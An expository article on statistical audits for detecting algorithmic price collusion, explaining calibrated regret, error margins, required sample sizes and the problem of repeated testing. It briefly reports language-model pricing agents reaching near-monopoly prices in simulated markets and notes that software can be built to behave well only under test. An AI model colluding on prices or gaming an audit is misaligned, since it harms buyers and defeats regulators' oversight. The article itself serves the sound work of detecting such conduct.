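# Testing pricing algorithms for collusion without a fixed end date

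## Pricing algorithms, collusion and the question of when an audit ends

A pricing algorithm is a program that sets a seller's prices and updates them as sales data come in. Airlines and hotels have used such programs for decades, and shops, ticket sellers and restaurants now use them too, as Chen (2026) describes in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*. Algorithmic collusion occurs when rival firms' programs reach and maintain supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above the competitive equilibrium, even though nobody at the firms has agreed to do so. The concept dates from around 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), and drew wide attention after a 2020 simulation study by Calvano and colleagues.

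In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) proposed a statistical test that a regulator could use to check whether a seller's algorithm competes, based on the seller's own log of prices and sales. The test gives one verdict, after a number of rounds that the regulator sets in advance. They left open whether such an audit could run without an end date.

### How programs reach high prices without communicating

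Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price is in each situation and mostly picks the price with the highest estimate. Their programs could see the previous round's prices, and each learned by trial and error to answer a rival's price cut with its own cut and later raise its price again. Once both programs respond this way, undercutting is no longer profitable and prices stay high. Nobody wrote the retaliation rule, so, as Hartline (2026) notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, an investigator who read the source code would find no intent to collude.

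High prices can also come from statistical error. Hartline describes work by Banchio and Skrzypacz on Q-learning programs that have no memory of past prices and therefore cannot retaliate. Such a program treats its past profits as draws from an unchanging market, but the market keeps changing because its rival is learning too. It also learns only what its own posted price earned, so a low price that did badly during a bad period may go untried for a long time. Asker and colleagues compared memoryless programs that were told what every price would have earned with programs that were told only their own results, and only the second group ended up with supracompetitive prices.

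Economists disagree about what causes the high prices in the best-known simulations, though buyers pay them whatever the cause. Den Boer and colleagues examined the algorithm that Calvano and colleagues had used and concluded that the evidence did not establish that it systematically learns collusive strategies.

Q-learning programs often need long training before they price well, whereas a firm can deploy a language model without training it for its market (*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, 2026). In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put the cheapest models from four providers into a simulated market with four sellers, told each to maximise long-run profit and gave them no means of communicating. Competing sellers in that market would charge 1.33, and a monopolist 2.05. When all four sellers ran Claude, they captured 79 percent of the extra profit that monopoly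 pricing would bring, compared with 72 percent for Gemini and 24 percent for DeepSeek. Sellers running GPT captured none of it, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. Sellers at the monopoly price have a strong incentive to undercut, since one that cut to 1.50 while the other three kept their prices would raise its profit per period from 0.20 to 0.34.

These are laboratory markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) cautions that most such studies use nearly identical agents in highly stylised settings, and that firms began using language models for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist. Some field evidence exists for older software. Assad and colleagues, whose work Lee summarises, found that margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

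### Why the law has trouble reaching them

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against price-fixing, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Rivals who keep prices up only by watching and matching one another have made no agreement, and the Supreme Court, in *Brooke Group* (1993), called that process "not in itself unlawful". The reason is partly practical. In a 1988 case that Hartline and colleagues quote, Judge Breyer conceded that such pricing is undesirable but saw no enforceable remedy, since a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to react. Pricing by two programs that have each learned to punish price cuts is clearly lawful under this rule.

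In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that competitors do not make an agreement merely by subscribing to the same price-recommendation service. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, Harrington finds existing law inadequate for this kind of case, though recent statutes and settlements have begun to address such cases.

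*The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) argues that the Sherman Act already covers algorithmic collusion. On this view, courts tolerated tacit collusion between people because they could not distinguish it from independent pricing or order a sensible remedy. When an algorithm sets prices, courts can test it for collusion and order the firm to use a different one. Courts have not adopted this theory, and Fisher (2025) reports no consensus on whether existing antitrust law covers autonomous collusion.

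Some lawmakers would go further and ban every channel through which algorithms might exchange information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that in some games a broad class of learning algorithms cannot make full use of what they learn without generating valuable information along the way. A blanket ban would therefore also affect programs moving toward competitive prices. They suggest that regulators look at outcomes, for instance by running statistical tests on deployment data.

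A regulator who wants to test an algorithm could read its code, run it on simulated inputs, or examine the records of what it did in the market. Reading code works well for simple rules such as "match the cheapest competitor", as Chen notes, but it requires expensive experts, may expose trade secrets and reveals little about how a neural network behaves. Simulation avoids those problems, but a regulator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and a firm could build software that behaves well only under test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. An audit of market records needs no access to the program and examines the prices that buyers actually faced, but it judges one run of the algorithm rather than the algorithm itself. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) imagine a seller who flips a coin to decide whether to run a collusive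 program or a competitive one. If the coin picks the competitive program, the seller should pass the audit, and they accept that result.

### Best response and regret

High prices in a log don't by themselves prove collusion, because costs or demand may be high. Hartline and colleagues therefore start by describing innocent behaviour. A seller is not colluding if it approximately best responds to its market, which means charging roughly the price that earns it the most given what rivals charge and what buyers will pay. Collusion requires a seller to pass up, in every round, profit it could have earned by undercutting its rivals, such as the 0.14 per period in Lee's market.

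The comparison holds rivals' prices fixed at what they were in each round. A seller that keeps its price high for fear of a price war may well be maximising its profit over the year, but it is not best responding in each round, and Hartline and colleagues deliberately count such outcomes as collusive. They do allow sellers to react to shared information, so hotels in a business district can all charge more on weekdays in response to demand.

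Failing to best respond does not prove collusion, since a seller may simply price badly. The GPT sellers in Lee's market, which priced above the monopoly level, seem to be an example. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, the computer scientist Aaron Roth says that "one way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb", and that this has not historically been illegal. Roth and colleagues showed that a seller who ignores its rival and draws mostly high prices at random can lead a well-behaved learning algorithm to set high prices too, without any threat. Hartline and colleagues reply in their 2025 paper that the audit would catch such a seller, and that good optimising algorithms are so easy to obtain that a profit-seeking firm has little reason to use a bad one. Their argument supports the audit as a regulatory rule, but it does not make every failed audit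 evidence of a conspiracy.

Regret turns best response into a number. Suppose a seller has unit cost $c$, and let $x^t(p)$ be the quantity it would have sold in round $t$ at price $p$, with rivals' prices as they were. Its profit at that price would have been $u^t(p) = (p-c)\,x^t(p)$. If it actually posted $p^1,\dots,p^T$ over $T$ rounds, its regret against the best single price is

$$\max_{p}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u^t(p)-u^t(p^t)\right],$$

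the average extra profit per round from posting one well-chosen price throughout. Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, is

$$\max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u^t(\sigma(p^t))-u^t(p^t)\right].$$

Here $\sigma$ is a substitution rule, which assigns to each price a replacement that applies wherever the seller used that price. "Turn every 0.66 into 0.60 and leave 0.30 alone" is such a rule. Calibrated regret is thus the average extra profit per round that the seller could have made by replacing each price it used, wherever it used it, with the best substitute. Replacing everything with one price is also a substitution rule, so calibrated regret can never be the smaller of the two measures. (The published test averages over the probabilities with which the algorithm chose its prices, which removes the luck of the draw.)

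A learning seller makes mistakes at first, so the requirement is only that its calibrated regret tends to zero as rounds accumulate. Known algorithms achieve this whatever the other sellers do, so each firm can comply on its own. If all sellers comply, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, a state in which no seller could gain by systematically replacing one of its prices with another.

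### Two sellers and a piece of private information

Hartline and colleagues use a market of two sellers, whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2, to show why the choice between the two measures matters. One buyer arrives per round, with a value for each seller's good drawn independently and uniformly from [0,1]. The buyer picks the good whose value exceeds its price by more, or buys nothing if each good's price exceeds its value. When each seller keeps to one price, the equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, and the sellers could collude at about 0.60 and 0.66. The demand formula implies that collusion raises Seller 1's profit per round from about 0.160 to 0.171 and Seller 2's from about 0.114 to 0.120. The share of buyers who buy anything falls from roughly 73 to 60 percent.

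Both measures of regret detect this simple form of collusion. They are equal when a seller always charges the same price, because there is only one price to replace. With its rival charging 0.66, Seller 1 would have earned 0.177 by charging about 0.52.

Now suppose Seller 1 can tell when a buyer values both goods at 0.5 or less, which is true of a quarter of buyers. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 charges the low-value buyers 0.30 and matches Seller 2's price for everyone else.

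| Seller 1's prices | Average profit per round |
|---|---|
| As played: 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.66 for the rest | 0.178 |
| Best single price for everyone, about 0.52 | 0.177 |
| 0.30 kept, 0.66 replaced by 0.60 | 0.191 |
| 0.30 kept, 0.66 replaced by about 0.52 | 0.197 |

No single price would have earned more than the prices Seller 1 posted, so its regret against the best single price is slightly negative and it passes that test. Seller 1's private information lets it earn money from low-value buyers, which offsets the money it gives up by not competing for the others. Calibrated regret separates the two effects. In the rounds where Seller 1 posted 0.66, a price of 0.60 would have earned more, and 0.52 more still. Its calibrated regret is about 0.019 per round, roughly a tenth of its profit, so it would fail a sufficiently precise test.

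In this example, even the weaker measure, regret against the best single price, would flag one of the two sellers. Seller 2 posts one price and could have gained about 0.008 per round by dropping to 0.57. In 2025, Hartline and colleagues described a market in which the measure flags neither seller, even though neither has private information. One seller manipulates the other's learning algorithm, and both charge supracompetitive prices in a constant fraction of rounds, yet regret against the best single price tends to zero for both. Calibrated regret cannot tend to zero for both sellers while their prices stay supracompetitive.

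### What a test can promise

A regulator cannot observe calibrated regret directly. The log records only the quantity sold at the price the seller posted in each round, so the regulator has to estimate what would have sold at other prices from rounds in which the algorithm posted them. The regulator also may not know the seller's production cost, so it gives the seller the benefit of the doubt by using plausible calibrated regret, the lowest calibrated regret the seller could have under any cost the regulator considers possible.

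Any verdict may be wrong because it relies on estimates. Statisticians therefore state a hypothesis, a claim that data can count against, and decide beforehand how often they will tolerate a mistaken verdict on it. Here the hypothesis is that the seller's calibrated regret is low. A false failure occurs when a seller with low calibrated regret fails, and a false pass occurs when a seller with high plausible calibrated regret passes. The test level, α, is the error probability allowed for one test.

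Hartline and colleagues use α to limit the probability of each kind of mistake. The regulator picks a target regret level $r$ that it will tolerate. A seller whose calibrated regret is at most $r$, and whose algorithm has tried enough prices to be auditable, must pass with probability at least 1 − α. A seller whose plausible calibrated regret is $2r$ or more must fail with probability at least 1 − α. The test gives no guarantee for sellers in between. A smaller α means fewer mistakes but requires more rounds of data.

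The level describes the test procedure, but it is easily misread as the chance that a particular seller who failed is innocent. Suppose a regulator audits 1,000 sellers once each at α = 0.05, and 980 of them have low regret while 20 have high regret. As many as 49 of the 980 may fail by chance, along with about 19 of the 20. Most of the failures would then be false, even though the test stayed within its stated error rate.

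That promise also covers only one verdict, which the regulator gives after a number of rounds $T$ that it chose in advance. Yet in their introduction Hartline and colleagues look forward to legal standards that would require algorithms "to continually pass such a test". A regulator has good reason to want this, because a seller that passes at round $T$ can switch to another program in the next round, or its old program can keep learning and start to charge higher prices. Their conclusion leaves open whether "auditing non-collusion can be formulated as a continuing process", and whether this can be done "without the regulator deciding a fixed time horizon T".

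## The audit with a fixed number of rounds

For their test, Hartline and colleagues assume that the seller chooses among $k$ price levels and has the same unit cost in every round. They also assume that the quantity it sells in a round lies between 0 and 1 and never rises when its price rises. Rivals may set any prices, and demand may change from round to round.

The log, or transcript, has three entries per round: the probabilities $\pi^t(p)$ with which the algorithm chose among the price levels, the price $p^t$ it posted, and the quantity it sold. The regulator must know that the algorithm really drew the price from those probabilities. A seller that chose its price after assessing each buyer could save its low prices for people who were never going to buy, and low prices would appear to sell badly in the log. Hartline and colleagues note that a seller can use cryptography to prove that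 it drew its prices honestly.

### From the log to an estimate of regret

For each round, the test computes a propensity score estimate of sales at every price. It divides the observed quantity by the probability of the posted price and puts zero for every other price:

$$\hat x^t(p)=\begin{cases} x^t(p)/\pi^t(p) & \text{if } p=p^t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose an algorithm posts 0.50 with probability 0.8 and 0.60 with probability 0.2, and would sell 0.4 units at the lower price and 0.3 at the higher. If it posts 0.60, the estimate of sales at that price is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 units, more than the seller could possibly sell. If it posts 0.50, the estimate for 0.60 is zero. Both estimates are far from the true value of 0.3, but their weighted average, 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0, equals it. Similarly, the estimate for 0.50 is 0.5 four times out of five and zero otherwise, which averages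 to the correct 0.4. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased.

The test then takes prices in pairs. For each price $p$ and each possible substitute $q$, it estimates how much more the seller would have earned per round by charging $q$ wherever it charged $p$:

$$\tilde R_{p,q}(c)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\pi^t(p)\left[\hat u^t(q)-\hat u^t(p)\right],$$

where $\hat u^t(p)=(p-c)\,\hat x^t(p)$ is the estimated profit at price $p$ in round $t$.

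The regulator finds the best substitute for each price and adds up the gains to get the estimated calibrated regret, $\tilde R(c)=\sum_p\max_q\tilde R_{p,q}(c)$. Each substitute can be chosen separately because it doesn't affect the gain from replacing any other price. With five prices, the regulator therefore needs to examine only 25 pairs instead of all 3,125 substitution rules.

With a unit cost of 0.1, the seller in the example earns 0.16 when it posts 0.50 and 0.15 when it posts 0.60. Replacing 0.60 with 0.50 would gain 0.01 in the 20% of cases in which the algorithm chooses 0.60, so its true regret for the round is 0.002. The estimate for this pair is −0.15 if the algorithm posts 0.60 and 0.04 if it posts 0.50, which also averages 0.002. The error in a single round is many times larger than the regret, so the test needs many rounds for the errors to cancel.

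Since the regulator doesn't know the cost either, it uses the lowest regret over all plausible costs. In the example, true regret is 0.002 at a cost of 0.1 and falls to zero at a cost of 0.2, where both prices earn 0.12. At a cost of 0.3 it is 0.008, because the seller should then have charged 0.60 all along. A regulator who knew demand exactly and thought any cost from 0.1 to 0.3 plausible would therefore put the seller's regret at zero. The calculation is easy, since each pair's regret is a straight line in the cost. Hartline traces the idea to Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, who studied advertising auctions and inferred what an advertisement is worth to a bidder by finding the value at which the bidder's regret would be lowest. The rule is lenient enough that some sellers with supracompetitive prices pass because a higher cost would justify those prices, as Hartline and colleagues later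 showed in a simulation.

### The error margin and the verdict

To the estimate, the regulator adds an error margin:

$$\delta^T=\frac{k\bar p}{T}\sqrt{2\ln(2k^2/\alpha)\,\sum_{t}\left(1+1/m_t\right)^{2}},$$

where $\bar p$ is the highest price level and $m_t$ is the smallest probability that the algorithm gave to any price in round $t$. If $m_t$ is the same in every round, say $\pi_{\min}$, this simplifies to

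$$\delta^T=k\bar p\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}}+1\right)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2k^2/\alpha)}{T}}.$$

The seller passes if its estimated regret plus the margin is at most $2r$, and fails otherwise. A seller that rarely tries some of its prices has a large margin and fails, even if its estimated regret is low. Hartline and colleagues intend this because they expect the seller to supply the evidence that it competes.

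The margin, $\delta^T$, protects against the two kinds of mistake in different ways. With probability at least 1 − α, the estimate is no more than $\delta^T$ below the seller's plausible calibrated regret. When it is, a seller whose regret is above $2r$ fails, because the estimate plus the margin is also above $2r$. This holds for any number of rounds the regulator sets in advance, so a short log does not make false passes more likely.

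Good sellers, however, need a long log. If a seller's calibrated regret is $r$, its estimate may be as high as $r+\delta^T$, and the regulator then adds the margin $\delta^T$ to that estimate. The total, $r+2\delta^T$, is at most $2r$ only if $\delta^T$ is at most $r/2$.

### How many rounds the test needs

The sample-size theorem of Hartline and colleagues puts the number of rounds at

$$2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}}+1\right)^{2}.$$

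At that number the margin equals $r$, which is twice what the proof in their appendix uses. The margin shrinks with the square root of $T$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds:

$$T=8\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}}+1\right)^{2}.$$

The 2025 refinement by Hartline and colleagues repeats the smaller number in its theorem, and its proof again relies on a margin of $r/2$, so the larger number is the safe one to use.

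The proof starts with a single pair of prices. In each round, the estimated regret for the pair differs from the true regret by some error. The algorithm settles its probabilities before it draws a price, so the error has an average of zero whatever happened in earlier rounds. Errors of this kind are known as martingale differences. They can depend on the past, but the past gives no clue as to whether the next one will be too high or too low on average. None is larger than

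$$d_t=\frac{\bar p}{T}\left(1+1/m_t\right).$$

By Azuma's inequality, a standard result about such sums, the errors add up to $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $\exp\!\left(-\varepsilon^2/(2\sum_t d_t^2)\right)$.

Total regret is a sum over $k$ prices, so if it is off by $\delta$, at least one pair must be off by $\delta/k$. The chance that any of the $k^2$ pairs goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, a step that mathematicians call the union bound. The unknown cost then doubles the count. Because the regulator picks the most favourable cost after seeing the data, the bound has to hold for all plausible costs at once. But a pair's error is a straight line in the cost, so it is enough to check the two ends of the range. Setting

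$$2k^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{2k^2\sum_t d_t^2}\right)=\alpha$$

and solving for $\delta$ gives the margin.

This argument has a small gap. Hartline and colleagues use a form of Azuma's inequality in which the limits $d_t$ are numbers known in advance, but the limits depend on chance if an algorithm adjusts how much it explores in response to past sales. A regulator can close the gap by setting a minimum exploration probability, failing any seller that goes below it, and using that minimum to calculate the margin.

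With five price levels, a top price of 1, and a target regret, minimum exploration probability and test level all equal to 0.05, we get $\ln(2k^2/\alpha)=\ln 1000\approx 6.91$, $(k\bar p/r)^2=10{,}000$ and $(1/\pi_{\min}+1)^2=441$. Eight times the product of these three terms is about 244 million rounds, whereas the theorem as stated gives 61 million.

| Rounds | Error margin | Highest estimated regret that passes |
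|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.390 | none |
| 15.2 million | 0.100 | 0 |
| 61 million | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 244 million | 0.025 | 0.075 |

Estimated regret is never negative, because leaving every price unchanged counts as a substitution rule, so no seller can pass this audit before round 15.2 million, however well it prices. At 61 million rounds, a seller whose true regret is 0.05 passes only if its estimated regret is 0.05 or lower, and the proof doesn't show that this is likely.

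A seller with one round per second would need almost eight years to complete 244 million rounds. The assumption of a constant unit cost is hard to defend over such a long period. Chassang and colleagues' test for procurement auctions lets costs vary between rounds, but it requires every firm's bids. Hartline and colleagues describe their bound as large and suggest using the audit in online markets with very frequent sales.

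The number of rounds is large partly because the proof treats every error as if it could be as large as the exploration probability permits, even though a price with a probability of 0.05 gets an estimate of zero in 19 rounds out of 20. An inequality that used the variance of the errors instead of their largest possible size would cut the number of rounds in this example by a factor of about 30.

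Even so, the audit in the example is lenient, because it guarantees a failure only for sellers whose regret is at least 0.10. The seller with private information in the previous section had a calibrated regret of about 0.019 and would probably pass. To be confident of failing that seller, the regulator would have to lower the target to about 0.0095, which by the same formula requires nearly 7 billion rounds. The test level matters much less, since cutting α from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the number of rounds by only two thirds.

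### Making an algorithm explore

Many good pricing algorithms stop posting prices that have done badly, which leaves the regulator with no data on those prices. Hartline and colleagues propose a simple remedy that doesn't require knowing the algorithm's code. In each round, with probability $k\pi_{\min}$, the seller ignores the algorithm and posts a price drawn uniformly from all $k$ levels. Otherwise, the seller posts the price the algorithm recommends. Each price therefore has a probability of at least $\pi_{\min}$ of being posted in every round.

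The algorithm now misses some rounds, so it must still perform well when rounds are missing at random. Hartline and colleagues call this property blackout robustness and argue that any algorithm with vanishing regret has it, whether demand is stable or adversarial. For such an algorithm, they prove that mixing in random prices adds at most $k\pi_{\min}$ to regret when the highest price is 1.

In the five-price example $k\pi_{\min}$ is 0.25, so a quarter of all prices are random and the bound on the added regret is five times the target. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a competitive seller will pass after making itself auditable. The actual loss is usually much smaller than the bound. Suppose the seller with unit cost 0.1 in the previous section's market faces a rival that charges 0.55 and can itself charge 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The best of these prices, 0.5, earns about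 0.160 per round, and a random price earns 0.091 on average, so using random prices in a quarter of rounds adds about 0.017 to regret.

That is well under the target of 0.05, but it is almost as much as the 0.019 of regret from collusion in the earlier example. A regulator who lowered the target to 0.0095 to catch that collusion could no longer promise that a competitive seller would pass. Reducing the exploration probability to 0.01 would lower the added regret to about 0.003 but raise the number of rounds to about 156 billion.

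Algorithms that learn from their own sales have to explore anyway, though far less than this audit requires. Hartline describes a variant of the learning algorithm Exp3 that uses the same propensity score to work out which prices are profitable. Over $n$ rounds, it explores at random with total probability $\sqrt[3]{(k\ln k)/n}$. For five prices and 244 million rounds, that is about 0.0032, or 0.00064 per price. If the least likely price had only that probability in each round, the error margin would be about 1.9, but the audit requires the estimate and margin together to be at most 0.10.

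A seller can avoid a permanent loss by exploring less over time. If the exploration probability in round $t$ is proportional to $t^{-1/4}$, the regret from random prices and the error margin both shrink towards zero at the rate $T^{-1/4}$. Exploration must not decline too quickly, because at $t^{-1/2}$ the margin stops shrinking. Hartline and colleagues require that $\sum_t\left(1+1/m_t\right)^2$ grow more slowly than $T^2/\ln T$, a condition they also use in a limit theorem with shrinking test levels.

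### Prices the seller never posts

The original test fails competitive sellers who avoid certain prices, even when they have good reasons. They may prefer 2.99 to 3.00, or know something about their buyers that rules a price out. In 2025, Hartline and colleagues relaxed the test by using the fact that a seller cannot sell more at a higher price. If the algorithm gives a price zero probability in some round, the regulator assumes that the seller would have sold as much at that price as at the nearest lower price with positive probability. If there is no such price, the regulator assumes the maximum quantity of 1. This gives an estimate of pessimistic regret, the highest calibrated regret consistent with what can be learned from the log.

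For a seller that posts 2.99 and never 3.00, the assumption adds at most a cent per unit to the pessimistic regret. It adds much more when prices are far apart. Take a seller with unit cost 0.1 that always charges 0.50, sells 0.4 units and earns 0.16. If 0.60 is also a price level, the regulator assumes that the seller would have sold 0.4 units there too and earned 0.20, even if the true quantity is 0.3 and the true profit 0.15. If 0.90 is a price level, the assumed profit is 0.32 and the pessimistic regret is at least 0.16, which is more than the five-price audit allows. The refinement therefore helps sellers that skip a few prices close to those they use, but does little for a seller that always charges the same price.

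Sellers may also choose their own price levels under the refined test, but the regulator then adds the largest gap between neighbouring levels to the estimate. With five levels between 0 and 1, the largest gap is at least one sixth, which is already above the 0.10 that the example allows. A seller would need at least ten levels to have any chance of passing, and the number of rounds rises faster than the square of the number of levels.

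The regulator cannot estimate the true regret from the data, although doing so would be fairer. Suppose a seller never posts the highest price level. In one possible market, nobody would buy at that price. In another, the seller would sell as much at that price as at the next level down. Both markets produce the same log, so any estimate the regulator computes from it is the same in both, but the seller's regret is higher in the second. Collecting more data at the same prices would not help the regulator distinguish between them.

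Hartline and colleagues call an estimate two-sided consistent if it approaches the true regret as rounds accumulate. This example shows that no estimate can do so for every log, so they settle for one-sided consistency, where the estimate does not remain below the true regret. They prove that any one-sided consistent estimate must eventually be at least as high as pessimistic regret, and that their own estimate is no higher than that in the limit. In that sense, no audit that reliably fails sellers with persistently high regret can be more lenient than this one.

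### Why the verdict covers one run

The seller from the previous section, who flips a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive program, passes the audit if the coin picks the competitive one. A regulator might prefer to judge the seller's whole procedure by its average regret over all possible outcomes, including both results of the coin flip. Hartline and colleagues prove that no method can estimate this average from a single log, even if the algorithm explores every price.

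Suppose the collusive program has regret 0.12 and the competitive one 0.02. A seller who always runs the collusive program has a procedure with regret 0.12, while a seller who flips a coin to choose between the two has a procedure with regret at most 0.07. If the coin selects the collusive program, both sellers produce the same log, so the regulator cannot estimate the regret of both procedures correctly from that log, however many rounds it contains. The test can still estimate the regret of the run itself, which is 0.12 in both cases. A regulator who wants to assess a program used by a hundred sellers cannot rely on one seller's log, because the program may have behaved differently for each of them.

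### Where the number of rounds enters

The regulator's choice of $T$ affects more than the date of the verdict. One effect concerns sellers that cannot or will not hand over their price probabilities. Hartline and colleagues show how to reconstruct the probabilities by counting how often each price appears in a window of neighbouring rounds. A longer window reduces the noise, but the probabilities drift within it as the algorithm learns. If no probability changes by more than $\varepsilon$ from one round to the next, a well-chosen window keeps the error below

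$$\left(4\varepsilon\ln\frac{2Tk}{\alpha}\right)^{1/3}$$

in all $T$ rounds at once, with probability at least 1 − α.

The sample-size result for this method also assumes that an algorithm due to run for $T$ rounds changes its probabilities by at most $T^{-\gamma}$ per round, for some positive $\gamma$, so its learning rate has to suit the length of the run. Exponential weights, a common learning algorithm, has a standard learning rate of $\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$ over $n$ rounds, which corresponds to a $\gamma$ of roughly 1/2. In the five-price example, a change of $T^{-1/2}$ per round allows reconstruction errors of up to 0.18, more than three times the exploration probability. Even with $\gamma=1$, the result requires more than $10^{34}$ rounds. It is an open question how to check from data that an algorithm learns slowly enough.

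Learning algorithms do not need a known end date. Hartline notes that exponential weights can reach its best regret guarantee without knowing the number of rounds. But the guarantee for mixing in random prices assumes that the original algorithm has low regret over every run of at least $T$ rounds. The seller therefore has to run the mixed version until the original algorithm has set $T$ prices, which takes $T/(1-k\pi_{\min})$ rounds on average, or about 325 million in the example.

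The error margin and the verdict depend most directly on $T$. Hartline and colleagues test regret averaged over rounds 1 to $T$, so changing $T$ changes the quantity they test. The margin covers estimation error only for the average over those $T$ rounds.

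## Why a test with a constant level cannot simply be repeated

The simplest way to drop the end date is to run the same test every day. Each evening the regulator adds the day's rounds to the log, recomputes the estimate and the margin at the same α, and gives a verdict. The chance of a false pass is at most α on any single day chosen in advance, but the proof doesn't limit the chance of at least one false pass across all the days.

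Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, draw this distinction for audits of whether deployed models treat groups of people fairly. Write $\phi_t=1$ if the test rejects its hypothesis at time $t$. An ordinary test ensures that, when the hypothesis is true, $P(\phi_n=1)\le\alpha$ at one preset $n$. If the auditor may look at any time and act on what it sees, the test has to ensure that

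$$P(\phi_t=1\ \text{for some}\ t\ge 1)\le\alpha .$$

### Repeated looks at a 5% test

Medical researchers met the problem early, because patients join a trial over several years and the organisers want to stop once one treatment proves better. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reports a survey of 40 cancer trials, of which 33 had analysed their results while still running. Most had no rule for when to stop.

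Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out the effect of such looks in 1969, and McPherson put the main figures into a two-page note for doctors in 1974 (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). Suppose two treatments are equally good, and the organisers test for a difference at the 5% level at evenly spaced points. The middle column below gives Pocock's figures for the chance that at least one test finds a difference. The last column gives the chance if every test used only new patients.

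| Number of looks | Same data, growing | Separate data each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | almost 100% |
| no limit | 100% | 100% |

The error grows more slowly on accumulating data because the looks overlap. The hundredth look shares 99 percent of its data with the ninety-ninth, so the result rarely changes between them. A different result becomes likely only once the data have grown by a large factor. Of the trials that show no false difference after 10 looks, about 22 percent show one by the hundredth look, and about 25 percent of the rest do by the thousandth. Each further tenfold increase in looks adds false differences in a similar share of the remaining trials, so the total error rises slowly towards 100 percent.

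If the organisers know how many looks they will take, they can use a stricter level at each. For ten looks, a level of about 1.06% brings the overall error rate back to 5%. Pocock applied this correction to a lymphoma trial with five planned analyses, for which the level is 1.58%. The last analysis was significant at 5% but not at 1.58%, so Pocock judged the result interesting but inconclusive. An audit without an end date cannot use this correction, because the number of looks must be set in advance.

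### The law of the iterated logarithm

The last row of the table follows from a theorem about sums of random errors. Let $S_n$ be the sum of $n$ independent errors, each with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Its standard error, the typical size of the sum, is $\sigma\sqrt n$. According to the law of the iterated logarithm,

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac{S_n}{\sigma\sqrt{2n\ln\ln n}}=1$$

with probability 1. Measured in standard errors, then, the sum keeps returning to heights close to $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$. Since that quantity grows without limit, the sum crosses any boundary of the form $a\sigma\sqrt n$ infinitely often, however large $a$ is.

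Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, imagined an unscrupulous experimenter who keeps sampling until the result passes the usual test. With $a=3.09$, a single test gives a false result at most one time in a thousand, but this experimenter is sure to get one eventually. A seller that may choose when to hand over its log is in the same position, even if the regulator tests the log only once.

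The errors in a pricing audit are not independent, but they are martingale differences. The law of the iterated logarithm extends to sums of martingale differences if their variance keeps accumulating and no single error is too large. (*Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) uses a 1967 theorem by Strassen for errors of this kind.) Both conditions hold with a fixed minimum exploration probability and regular sales. The audit's margin is then at most a constant multiple of the standard error, so the accumulated error will eventually exceed it, and a constant level cannot give a guarantee for all time.

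The height $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ grows slowly, from 1.97 at a thousand observations to 2.46 at a billion. The statistician I. J. Good, whom Science 2.0 quotes, considered the objection to repeating a test "theoretical rather than practical" for a threshold of three standard errors, since reaching it could take billions of years of sampling. But Pocock's figures show that the problem is practical at the usual 5% threshold of 1.96.

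The published audit is far more cautious than either. In the five-price example, its margin allows an error of about $78/\sqrt T$ in each pair of prices, while the standard error for a pair is at most about $3.7/\sqrt T$. A false pass would require at least one pair to be off by 21 standard errors, which won't happen in the lifetime of any market. If exploration declines over time, the margin even grows relative to the standard error, and the crossings eventually stop. The wide margin that provides this protection is also why the test needs so many rounds. A regulator who adopted a tighter margin to save data would lose most of the protection and would then need a proof that covers every look.

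Some statisticians deny that repeated looks matter. Frank Anscombe, reviewing a book by Armitage in 1963, wrote that "Sequential analysis is a hoax", because the meaning of the data should depend on what experimenters observed and not on when they might have stopped. This view is Bayesian, meaning that the analysis starts from a prior probability and updates it with the data. Armitage (2013), in *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, recalls doubting that researchers should have to turn vague prior beliefs into numbers. A regulator would have even more trouble, because the seller it accuses could challenge its prior probability of collusion and it would have to defend that number. The regulator would also still have no limit on how often the procedure clears the sellers that are hardest to catch.

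### False passes, early failures and a third verdict

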